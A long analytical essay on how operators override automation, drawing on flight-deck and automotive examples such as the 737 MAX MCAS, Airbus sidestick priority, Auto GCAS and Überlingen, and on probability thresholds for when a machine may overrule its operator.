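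In an experiment published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated complacency among people monitoring automation. Non-pilots did simplified flight tasks on a computer, steering by hand and managing fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges for faults. The automation sometimes missed a fault, which the participants were supposed to catch. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

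Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, while those whose automation had changing reliability caught about 82%. Other participants who had only the gauges to watch had little trouble catching the failures, so the gauges were not too hard to read. People had stopped looking at the gauges often enough because they had other work and the automation seemed predictable.

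Only about 32% of needed overrides would come in time, assuming a 33% chance of noticing, the model's invented times and a generous 20-second window. We can't take a figure for the flight deck from the experiment, because trained pilots may monitor better than volunteers. But the experiment's automation also failed far more often than any certified assistant should, and a pilot who has seen thousands of correct actions has even less reason than the volunteers to expect a wrong one.

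### Remedies and how well they work

Shared confirmation requires the operator to carry out part of the action, so it can't go ahead if she stays silent. The Cranfield team proposed one version, a split fuel switch, but did not test it. Olson and Sarter's results suggest that it would prevent actions the pilot had overlooked, but that pilots would still approve some they had misunderstood. Asking the pilot to name the failed engine before the assistant shows its own answer would take longer but might help more, because she would have to look at the instruments instead of agreeing with a message.

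Attention checks, such as a warning when a driver looks away or takes her hands off the wheel, can change behaviour without preventing a crash. In a test-track study that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018, 76 drivers supervised a car that steered very reliably until it met an obstacle it would not avoid. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) still hit the obstacle while looking at it. Some had expected the car to deal with it. Similarly, a camera that tracks a pilot's gaze could confirm that she has looked at the countdown, but not that she has noticed it names the wrong engine.

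There is better evidence that varied work keeps people engaged, including the research on alternating manual and automatic operation that the National Academies cite. In the 1993 experiment, changing the automation's reliability greatly improved monitoring, but no airline would make an assistant less reliable to achieve this. Giving the pilot a task back at intervals is a more practical way to break up the monitoring. Amy Pritchett told Aerospace America that the FAA had issued a safety alert to encourage pilots to fly more themselves. Flying more should help them keep their skills, but the alert is not evidence that it improves their monitoring.

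Dorrit Billman and colleagues at NASA reported in 2025 that, on initial measures, an online training module improved pilots' monitoring and their anticipation of what came next. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, second takeovers were one second faster than first ones, which indicates that practice in taking over also helps. In service, though, the assistant's first serious error may come years after the pilot last practised stopping one. Simulator sessions should therefore include errors that the pilot doesn't expect, and instructors should record how many pilots never notice them and how quickly the others respond.

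## How an override is built and how it fails

Suppose the pilot notices, with four seconds left on the countdown, that the assistant is about to cut fuel to the healthy engine, and she decides to stop it. Whether she succeeds now depends on the override control and what it is connected to.

### What the control has to do

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Within reach | She may need both hands and cannot search a panel |
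| One simple act | A menu takes seconds, and people under stress make mistakes in it |
| Effective in every mode | She may want to stop the assistant because she doesn't know which mode it is in |
| Independent of the software it stops | Frozen or faulty software may not process a request to stop |
| Confirmed to the operator | She may otherwise fight an assistant she believes is off, or rely on one that is no longer working |
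| Leaves a safe and known state | An action stopped halfway can be worse than one finished or never begun |

Some of these requirements conflict. A switch that cuts power to the fuel valve's motor is independent of the software, but it may leave the valve half closed. A "stop" message to the software can return the valve to its open position before the software stops, but only if the software still works. Designers can provide both, with the power switch as a backup. Similarly, making a control easier to operate increases the chance that someone will operate it by accident.

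*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers. Eleven concern overriding or shutting down the machine. One of these requires that the operator be able to take "partial or full manual control", which a single off switch can't provide.

### Stopping, correcting, taking back and switching off

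An operator can override an assistant in four ways. In the engine drill, the pilot might stop one action by refusing the fuel cut. She might correct it by changing "engine 2" to "engine 1". She might take back one task, such as control of the thrust levers, and leave the checklist to the assistant. Or she might switch the whole assistant off.

The Cranfield assistant offered only the last of these. An invented example shows how strongly that can discourage refusals. Suppose letting a wrong step through does 20 units of harm, doing one step by hand is as bad as 1 unit, and losing the assistant for the rest of the drill is as bad as 10. If the pilot can refuse a single step, refusing is worthwhile when she thinks the chance of an error is above 1/20, or 5%. If refusing switches everything off, the threshold is 10/20, or 50%. On these numbers, she would then be right to let through a step she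 thinks is 40% likely to be wrong.

A full shutdown is still necessary because an operator may see that the aircraft is behaving abnormally without knowing which function is causing it. It works best as the last of several options.

### The autopilot disconnect button

The US rule for airliner autopilots, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, covers most of the requirements in the table. Each pilot must have a quick disconnect for the autopilot on the control wheel (or equivalent) and one for the automatic thrust on the thrust levers. After the autopilot disconnects, each pilot must get a visual and audible warning distinct from all other cockpit warnings. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication of the current mode.

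The rule also limits how much the flight path can change when the autopilot disengages. In normal conditions, the change must be minor enough for the crew to manage easily. In rare or abnormal conditions it may be larger, but recovery must not require exceptional skill or strength.

Pilots are taught that only one pilot, human or automatic, should fly at a time, but they don't always press the disconnect button before taking the controls. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) reports that in every case studied by human factors researchers and US accident investigators, pilots tried to override the autopilot by grabbing the controls. In one case, the aircraft pitched suddenly at 2.3 g and then oscillated, injuring four people in the cabin. AIN's *Autopilot safety fears prompt airworthiness rewrite* (2006) cites the fatal upset of a Greek government Falcon 900B in 1999 as one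 reason for revising the autopilot rule. The current rule therefore also covers instinctive overrides, and the autopilot may not create a potential hazard when a pilot simply pushes or pulls against it. For helicopters, eCFR's *§ 29.1329 Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* requires an autopilot that one pilot can overpower.

In 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, after its crew and autopilot worked against each other. Japan's accident investigation commission found that the first officer had accidentally selected go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The crew engaged the autopilot and pushed the control column forward to keep descending. In that mode, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot, which countered the push by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, towards nose-up. The crew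 eventually disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. When thrust increased, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died. Airbus had already offered a modification that would have let a firm push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode, but the airline had not yet installed it.

### Priority between two sidesticks

Most Airbus airliners have a sidestick for each pilot, and moving one does not move the other. If both pilots move their sticks, the computers add the two inputs, up to the maximum from one stick, so a full pull back by one pilot and a full push forward by the other cancel out. A voice announces "dual input" and lights flash, but neither pilot can feel the other's input through the stick.

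A pilot settles the conflict by holding down a red button on the stick, which disables the other stick. A voice announces which side has priority, and a red arrow lights up in front of the pilot who has lost control. If both pilots press their buttons, the last to press gets priority. Holding the button for 40 seconds locks out the other stick until either pilot presses a button again. The same button also disconnects the autopilot.

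The "last press wins" rule lets either pilot take over when the other is endangering the aircraft, but the other can then take control back. On Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that stalled and fell into the Atlantic in 2009, the pilot in the left seat announced that he was taking control and took priority. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reported in 2012 that the other pilot took it back almost immediately without saying so. If an AI assistant could reclaim control like this, the operator's override would last only until the assistant's next command. A designer who copies this mechanism should therefore not give the assistant the same right to take control as the operator.

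### Steering and braking in cars

A driver's most natural override is to steer or brake, so the car has to distinguish a deliberate movement from a knee brushing the wheel. Two UN regulations set different requirements for this because the driver has different duties under each.

UN Regulation 171 covers driver assistance systems, which require the driver to keep watching the road. The 01 series of amendments, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) published in September 2025, lets the driver switch the system off at any time. The driver can also override the steering assistance by turning the wheel, which may not take more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Small corrections, such as steering around a pothole, need not end the assistance. The driver overrides the speed control by braking or accelerating harder than the system does, and so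 can take back either steering or speed and leave the other to the car.

The 50-newton figure is a maximum, meant to keep the override easy. It has some support from a bench test by carmakers and suppliers. According to OICA, the carmakers' trade body, all participants agreed that the force was easy to handle. But people at a test bench know what is coming, so the result is weaker evidence about a startled driver on a motorway.

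UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, where the car drives itself on motorway-type roads until it asks the driver to take over. An accidental override is more dangerous here because the driver may not be watching. Amendment 4 requires a steering input to exceed a threshold of both force and duration to override the system. The manufacturer chooses the threshold, varies it according to whether the driver appears attentive, and justifies it to the approval service. A driver counts as attentive if, for instance, a camera shows her looking mainly at the road ahead or in the mirrors.

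The off switch is also protected, for example by requiring a double press, a long press or two simultaneous inputs. When the system switches off, the car must make sure that the driver is in control of the steering, perhaps by checking that she is holding the wheel. Braking while holding the wheel switches off the whole system. If she brakes without holding it, her braking can override the speed control, but the car keeps steering and prompts her to take over. In some imminent collisions the car may reduce or suppress her input, which is a different kind of design from an override.

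A single press disconnects the automation in an aircraft, while these cars need two, because an accidental disconnection is more dangerous in a car. An airliner in cruise usually continues much as before for several seconds while the warning sounds. A car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres each second and may leave its lane before the driver understands the warning.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots repeatedly overrode an automatic function that then moved the same control surface again. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

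The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which made its nose too easy to raise when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS compensated by moving the stabiliser towards nose-down. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. It used one of the aircraft's two sensors for the wing's angle to the air, and each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

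The pilots had four controls that could counter it:

| Control | What it did | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | Raised the nose with the elevator, a smaller surface behind the stabiliser | The stabiliser could overpower it, and pulling back did not stop MCAS |
| Electric trim switches on the control wheel | Stopped MCAS and moved the stabiliser back | MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot let go |
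| Two cutout switches | Cut electric power to the stabiliser's motor | The stabiliser stayed where it was, and the trim switches stopped working too |
| Hand-turned trim wheel | Moved the stabiliser by cable | It was slow, and could be too stiff to turn at high speed |

On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop a runaway trim motor by pulling the control column against it. Boeing designed MCAS to disable that cutoff while it was active, because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back. A pilot who relied on the old response would have found that it no longer stopped the motor.

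According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, one angle sensor on Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept reversing the stabiliser movements with his trim switches, then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to undo each movement. The stabiliser moved further nose-down until the pilots could no longer hold the aircraft.

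A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the previous evening. They used the cutout switches, turned the power back on, saw the trim move again and cut it off for the rest of the flight. They landed safely, with a third pilot on the flight deck to help, but didn't record in the maintenance log that they had cut off the trim. The switches could work, but the crew had to recognise the problem as a trim failure while also dealing with a false stall warning that shook the control column and with speed and altitude readings that disagreed.

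The Ethiopian crew used the switches too. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report (2019), MCAS activated twice, and the pilots trimmed back only part of the way before cutting power to the trim motor. A third MCAS command then had no effect, but the stabiliser was at 2.3 units on the trim scale, down from 4.6 before the first activation, so the pilots still had to pull hard on the control column. The engines remained at takeoff thrust and the aircraft kept accelerating, which made the trim wheel harder to turn. The first officer tried the wheel and said it wasn't working.

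About two and a half minutes after the cutout, the recorder logged two brief nose-up inputs from the electric switches. The stabiliser responded, so its power must have been back on. About five seconds after the second input, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1.0, and the crew never regained control.

In its comments on Ethiopia's final report (2022), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed about the role of MCAS but wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and thrust. The criticism is fair about the sequence, since trimming fully before cutting power to the trim motor would have made the aircraft much easier to fly. After the Lion Air accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told pilots in a note that they could do this. But an override that is safe only if the pilot first moves the stabilizer back poorly suits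 a crew with several alarms sounding.

The MAX's cutout switches also gave pilots less choice than those on the previous 737 model. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that one of the two switches on the older model cut off only the automatic trim, so pilots could still use their electric trim switches. On the MAX, either switch cut off both. The older layout would have let the Ethiopian crew stop MCAS and keep the electric trim they needed to undo its effects, but it might not have saved the flight, because Boeing's checklist told pilots to move both switches on either model.

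The FAA approved a redesign of MCAS in November 2020. The system now compares both angle sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much. It activates once for each real rise to a high angle, instead of repeating while the reading stays high. It can't move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter by pulling the column. The FAA also required simulator training and new checklists, and in 2021 EASA let crews pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stall warning. Most of these changes make an override less necessary or easier to sustain, which is sounder than relying on pilots to find the right switch faster.

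### What happens after an override

Once the pilot has refused the fuel cut, she needs to know who controls the fuel switch, which items are unfinished and what the assistant will do next. The display might show "Engine 2 fuel ON, yours. Items 5 to 9 waiting." Some of those items may no longer make sense, so the assistant has to hold back every item that depended on the refused one. For example, it should not release extinguishing agent into an engine that the pilot has decided to keep running.

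Mavridou and colleagues found 13 requirements about making human and machine responsibilities clear. One is that the system must indicate whether the human or the machine should perform an operation at a given time. They also quote a robot safety standard under which autonomous work resumes after a detected failure only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace. Restarting it from there keeps that person out of the robot's way when it moves.

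Whether an assistant may resume by itself depends on what the override probably meant:

| Event | When the system may resume |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance: driver accelerates | By itself, up to the current maximum speed |
| Driver assistance: braking slows the car by no more than 30 km/h in two seconds | By itself, with a gradual increase in acceleration |
| Driver assistance: harder braking | After a separate act by the driver, though it may still help keep a safe distance |
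| Driver assistance: emergency braking has stopped the car | After the driver acts |
| Automated lane keeping: driver has switched it off | After a deliberate act, with the driver belted in and available |
| Original MCAS: pilot releases the trim switch | By itself, after five seconds |
| Revised MCAS: one activation has finished | Only after the angle has returned to normal and risen again |

The original braking rule, in UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), required a separate act to resume the system after any braking that overrode it. The rule now requires that act only above a limit corresponding to an average deceleration of about 4.2 m/s², which is hard braking. A driver who brakes at 3 m/s² for a pedestrian the car has not detected could therefore lift her foot to look again and find the car accelerating. Automatic resumption is convenient in ordinary traffic, but braking force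 doesn't reliably show whether the driver disagreed with the system or only wanted to slow down briefly.

If an override interrupts a manoeuvre such as a lane change, the 01 series requires the car to abandon the manoeuvre unless the driver's steering supports it or is only a small correction. The text may soon change again. UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records the adoption of a 02 series, and such amendments normally take at least six months to come into force.

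A reasonable rule for an assistant on the flight deck is that it may not repeat a refused action on the same evidence. If the pilot refuses a fuel cut and a second sensor later confirms the fire, the assistant can propose the cut again, but it must show the new evidence and ask for approval again. The original MCAS had no such rule. The pilot's trim input only paused it, and it then acted again on the same faulty reading.

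### Testing an override

Engineers first test the override with all systems working. They operate it in every mode and at the worst moment of each action, and measure the force it needs, how long it takes and how much the aircraft moves. FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), guidance on meeting the autopilot rule, includes tests in which pilots override the autopilot and the automatic thrust. It also lists a separate evaluation of the pitch trim during an autopilot override, which was the source of the danger at Nagoya.

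The second set of tests should expose people to the whole failure. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unintended MCAS movement in a simulator without simulating the faulty sensor that could cause it. The pilots saw the stabiliser move but did not get the stall warning or the speed and altitude alerts that came with it in the accidents. A test of the engine assistant should likewise include the fire bell, the radio calls and the half-finished checklist, and continue until the pilot has the aircraft stable and knows which checklist items she must complete.

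Engineers also have to test the override by deliberately breaking it. They can disconnect a button's wire, jam its contacts, freeze the assistant's software in the middle of an action, or make the display show "off" while the assistant still has control. The US autopilot rule requires manufacturers to assess what happens if the system fails to disengage on command. For each fault, the operator should have another way to stop the assistant and some sign that she needs to use it.

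A broken override can go unnoticed for months because operators rarely use it. If an override fails at a small constant rate, the chance that it is broken when needed is roughly the failure rate multiplied by half the time between checks. For a hypothetical button that fails once in 100,000 hours, that chance is 0.005% with a check every 10 hours and 1.5% with a check every 3,000 hours. If the assistant also makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours, the error will occur while the button is broken about once in 2 billion hours with 10-hour checks, but about once in 7 million hours with 3,000-hour checks.

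Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If the button sends its signal through the same computer that runs the assistant, one frozen processor can both cause the error and disable the override, and checking the button before every flight would do little to prevent that joint failure.

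## When the machine may resist or correct the human

Some aircraft and cars have software that can overrule the operator. An Airbus limits how hard its pilot can pull up, and some US fighters automatically roll upright and climb when they are about to hit the ground. Either the operator or the software may be wrong when this happens.

### Two positions on the last word

The strongest reason for always letting the operator make the final decision is that designers can't foresee every emergency. *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent human-error accidents?"; Inagaki, 2018) describes a car whose steering locks when the driver tries to change lanes in front of an approaching vehicle. The lock is useful, but if a full petrol tanker just ahead brakes suddenly and the driver can't stop in time, she might reasonably prefer to swerve and risk a lesser collision.

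An override also protects against faults in the machine. One bad sensor can make software take a wrong action and then reject the operator's correction. A pilot looking out of the window may be the only check that doesn't depend on that sensor. The 737 MAX crews had to counter software that kept acting on a false reading. An operator who answers for the result also has a strong claim to decide it. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, describes pilots as adamant about having final authority.

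Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue for exceptions to the human's final authority. They ask whether a machine should do nothing when it detects that a person has failed to act in time. Final authority is of little use to a person who is distracted, disoriented or too slow. Inagaki and Sheridan also question blaming an operator for an accident that left her no time to respond, merely because she formally held all the authority.

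The two positions are closer if we distinguish authority over a single command from authority over the system. A fighter pilot who leaves an automatic recovery system switched on has agreed in advance that it may act when she can't. She consented without knowing the circumstances, which gives her less control than an override would, but she still decided whether the system could intervene at all.

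### Airbus's hard limits and Boeing's soft ones

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers process the pilot's inputs and send electrical signals to the control surfaces, so they can also keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it can fly safely. Airbus extended this protection to all the critical operational limits of its airliners, starting with the A320 in 1988 (Airbus, 2023). Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner, the later 777, took a different approach.

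| | Airbus A320, all systems working | Boeing 777, all systems working |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot pulls back as far as possible | The aircraft goes to its limit and stays there | The control gets heavier near the limit, but she can pull past it |
| Pilot keeps rolling | The bank stops at 67 degrees | The wheel pushes back beyond about 35 degrees, but she can overpower it |
| Removing the limits | They weaken or disappear after certain failures; no switch selects the mode without them | A switch disconnects the flight computers |

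The Airbus limits are "hard" and Boeing's are "soft". Airbus (2023) says its protections are meant to allow the best performance while minimising the risk of losing control or overstressing the aircraft. With these protections, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick fully back at once, without having to feel for the point where the wing stalls. Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* adds that human error contributes to most airline accidents, and that using the same protections on every model simplifies training and maintenance.

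Boeing's stated philosophy, quoted in Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus*, is that "the pilot is the final authority". According to Airways, Boeing aircraft use control resistance, visual alerts and spoken warnings to show the crew that they are near a limit, but the pilot can exceed it in an emergency.

The pilots' case for soft limits rests mostly on structural load. An airliner must withstand 2.5 times its weight (2.5 g) without lasting damage and 3.75 g without breaking. A pilot about to hit a mountain might accept lasting damage to the wings to avoid it. Aviation Today (1999) quotes Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot working for the US pilots' union, as saying that hitting terrain damages the structure more than excess load does.

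Supporters of this view cite a China Airlines Boeing 747SP that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. Its crew pulled roughly 5 g in the recovery, which damaged the tail, and landed safely in San Francisco. However, the aircraft had lost power on one engine and rolled over while the captain was concentrating on other things, and a working hard limit on bank might have prevented the dive. The same protection that could have stopped the crew from pulling 5 g could also have made that recovery unnecessary.

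An incident in November 2014 is better evidence against hard limits. A Lufthansa A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position. From the frozen readings, the computers calculated that the wing was close to stalling, and they pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent by holding the stick well back. The pilots had no direct control for switching off this stall protection. With help from maintenance staff on the ground, they later switched off one of the units supplying the computers with air data, which put the aircraft into a mode without the protection.

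Protections of either kind need reliable sensors. When Airbus's computers detect certain failures, they switch from "normal law" to "alternate law", and Airbus notes that the pilot then has to keep the limits in mind. The computers may therefore stop enforcing the limits when the crew is already dealing with a failure. At Bilbao, the protections stayed active despite faulty sensors, because two sensors agreed on a wrong value and the computers discarded the correct value from the third.

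### A fighter that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground. It is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. DefenceTalk reports 34 such accidents involving US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that these accidents account for 75% of F-16 pilot fatalities. Ground warnings had not solved the problem, partly because high acceleration can drain blood from a pilot's brain, leaving the pilot unconscious and unable to respond.

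On the F-16, the software continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile from an onboard database. According to Thuloweit in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the system activates as soon as the predicted path touches that profile. It then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground, and returns control to the pilot.

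Thuloweit describes a trainee who passed out during a practice dogfight over the American Southwest and survived. He woke to hear his instructor calling "recover" and saw the ground approaching fast. The system had already started to roll the aircraft upright, and he began pulling too. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, describes a similar recovery in *Auto GCAS*, where the waking pilot added to the system's pull.

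Lockheed Martin lists an override function for Auto GCAS, and Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, note that pilots can also turn the whole system off during operations. Auto GCAS therefore clearly departs from the rule that the human acts first, but it largely leaves the final decision with the pilot. In practice, the system triggers so late that a conscious pilot has almost no time to judge whether the recovery is necessary.

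The designers ranked three requirements:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid hitting the ground.

The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* introduces an open-source system whose lowest priority is avoiding the ground, after not endangering the aircraft and not interrupting normal flying. If the software can't verify which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, because a "recovery" based on a wrong answer could pull the aircraft into the ground. If it often interrupted normal flying, pilots would turn it off and lose its protection.

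The second requirement determined the timing. Lyons and colleagues describe test flights in which pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety so that engineers could tell whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The flights showed how late a recovery had to start for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. The system has to act between that point and the last moment at which the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground, an interval called the "nuisance budget". Earlier systems used height above the ground, which is a poor measure because a steep dive leaves much less time than a shallow approach at the same height.

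Two chevrons on the display in front of the pilot move together as a recovery gets closer, so a conscious pilot can see it coming and pull up first.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives totals of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both sets of totals are undated. FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s had no accident of this type in more than eight years after the system was installed. This is stronger evidence than any single rescue because it doesn't require judging what would otherwise have happened.

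It can be difficult to judge whether the system saved an aircraft. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents in F-22s, which have a simpler version of the system that uses a minimum altitude set by the pilot. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only one, from 2020, when a disoriented pilot had rolled to 135 degrees and was diving at about 600 mph. In the 2016 incident, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered by himself, so the incident is evidence for good warnings rather than for letting a machine take control.

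Other services are adopting the idea. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports that a related system for older F/A-18s would begin entering service in 2026. The system first gives visual and audible warnings and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. It can't add power, because those aircraft have manual throttles. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will also fit Auto GCAS to its newer Super Hornets and Growlers. The Navy acknowledged in budget documents, quoted in Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025), that the technology could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades.

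Light aircraft are harder to protect from ground collisions than fighters because they can't climb as steeply. The software can compensate by considering a left or right turn as well as a straight climb. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, tested such a system over 53 flights. It rarely interfered with normal flying, but the tests exposed critical deficiencies in the software. LeClair and colleagues want the pilot to be able to disconnect the system and take manual control immediately, probably with the ordinary autopilot disconnect.

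### Überlingen: the right advice, ignored

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a system that communicates with its counterpart in the other aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late, and 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev crew to descend.

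Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb and the 757 crew to descend. The 757 crew complied. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the system had told them to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The Tupolev crew and the controller agreed with each other, but both were wrong. TCAS had coordinated the two aircraft's manoeuvres, but the controller didn't know that it had told the 757 crew to descend. Agreement between the humans was therefore a poor safeguard. If the Tupolev crew had followed TCAS, the aircraft would almost certainly have missed each other.

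It doesn't follow that TCAS should have taken control of the Tupolev. Germany's accident investigation bureau found in 2004 that the rules and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had no clear instruction about whether to obey TCAS or the controller. By then, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, had made the rule explicit that pilots follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise. This gives the machine's advice priority over the controller's instruction but leaves the pilot in control of the aircraft. Airbus later added an autopilot mode that flies the TCAS manoeuvre, though the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot.

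The 757 crew also died, although they had followed the TCAS instructions. A machine that coordinates two operators also has to work when one of them does not comply, and engineers later improved the logic TCAS uses to reverse its advice in that situation.

### Germanwings: valid authority, used to kill

On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the flight deck. The co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The aircraft descended from 38,000 feet for about ten minutes and hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. France's BEA concluded in 2016 that the co-pilot had acted deliberately.

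None of the aircraft's hard limits prevented this, because a steady descent is well within the flight envelope. The ground proximity alarm sounded, but a warning doesn't help when the person receiving it wants the outcome. The flight deck door also let the co-pilot lock out the captain, who outranked him. Manufacturers had strengthened such doors after the attacks of September 2001 so that people inside could keep out attackers.

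A rule that the human at the controls must always prevail can allow a pilot to crash an aircraft deliberately, as the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 did in the Alps in 2015. Software could have rejected the 100-foot altitude he selected without judging his motives, because that altitude was below the terrain. But he could then have disconnected the autopilot and flown down by hand. An automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) for airliners would have been another obstacle, unless he could switch that off too.

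Removing every off switch would create other dangers. A pilot with no working engines may have to land in a field or on water, and a wrong terrain database could make a safe approach look like a collision. A pilot determined to crash could also shut down the engines. The accident is a reason to make some destructive commands harder for one person to carry out, but it provides little evidence about how often a machine with an absolute veto would do harm. The BEA's recommendations focused on pilots' mental health, medical confidentiality and support for pilots who fear losing their licences.

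### Inagaki's argument

Inagaki and Sheridan use probability to compare a machine that warns with one that acts. They consider two kinds of driver error. The driver may fail to do something necessary, such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply, or may do something dangerous, such as moving into a lane where a faster car is approaching.

For braking, the computer has to recognise that the situation is unsafe and that the driver isn't braking. A warning also requires her to respond. If the computer's two judgements fail independently, the chances of preventing the accident when she has failed to brake are:

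with a warning = P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised) × P(driver responds)

with automatic braking = P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised)

With invented values of 95%, 99% and 70%, where 70% is the driver's chance of responding to a warning, a warning prevents 66% of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%. Since the driver's chance of responding can't exceed 100%, automatic braking is always at least as good as a warning when the driver really has failed to act. It can also start later because it doesn't have to leave the driver time to react, and waiting gives the computer more data and reduces false alarms. Auto GCAS, which triggers at the last moment, uses the same advantage.

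When a driver begins a dangerous lane change, the car can warn her, make the steering wheel stiffer (soft protection), or cancel her steering (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the most accidents because the other two work only if she gives up the manoeuvre. But the computer has to infer her intention early, for example from glances in the mirror, and it is more likely to be wrong about this than about whether she is pressing the brake.

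Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that letting the machine take authority is sometimes indispensable for safety. Their comparison shows why a warning isn't always enough, but by itself it can't show that intervention is worthwhile. The computer makes false judgements equally often whether it warns or acts, but the consequences are worse when it acts. Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, whereas a needless warning is only annoying. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge this difference, but their equations don't quantify it.

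In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept a system that blocked their lane change, even though that system prevented more accidents than a warning did and never misjudged the situation. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that takes an action they failed to take, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Auto GCAS fits this pattern because the pilot almost always wants to avoid hitting the ground too.

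### A threshold for letting the machine prevail

A simple calculation can include the omitted losses. Let *p* be the chance that the operator's command is wrong, given everything the machine has detected. Let Lb be the loss from blocking a correct command, and Lw the loss from obeying a wrong one.

Blocking the command has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × Lb, and obeying it has an expected loss of *p* × Lw. Blocking is better when

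*p* > Lb / (Lb + Lw)

If obeying a wrong command does ten times as much harm as blocking a right one, the machine should block a command only when the chance that the human is wrong exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If blocking a right command is ten times worse, the threshold is about 91%.

A threshold of about 9% allows machines to intervene less often than it seems to, because *p* is easy to overestimate. Suppose one command in 10,000 is wrong, and a detector catches 99% of the wrong commands but also flags one right command in 1,000. In a million commands, it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags about 1,000. A flagged command therefore has a 9.0% chance of being wrong, which is just below the threshold, so the machine should obey. Reducing the false flags to one in 10,000 right commands raises that chance to about 50%.

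Soft protection changes the calculation because the operator can push through. Suppose operators who are right push through 90% of the time, while those who are wrong do so only 30% of the time. With the same losses of 1 and 10, and ignoring the effort of pushing, the best choice depends on *p* as follows:

| Chance that the command is wrong | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 1.4% | Obey |
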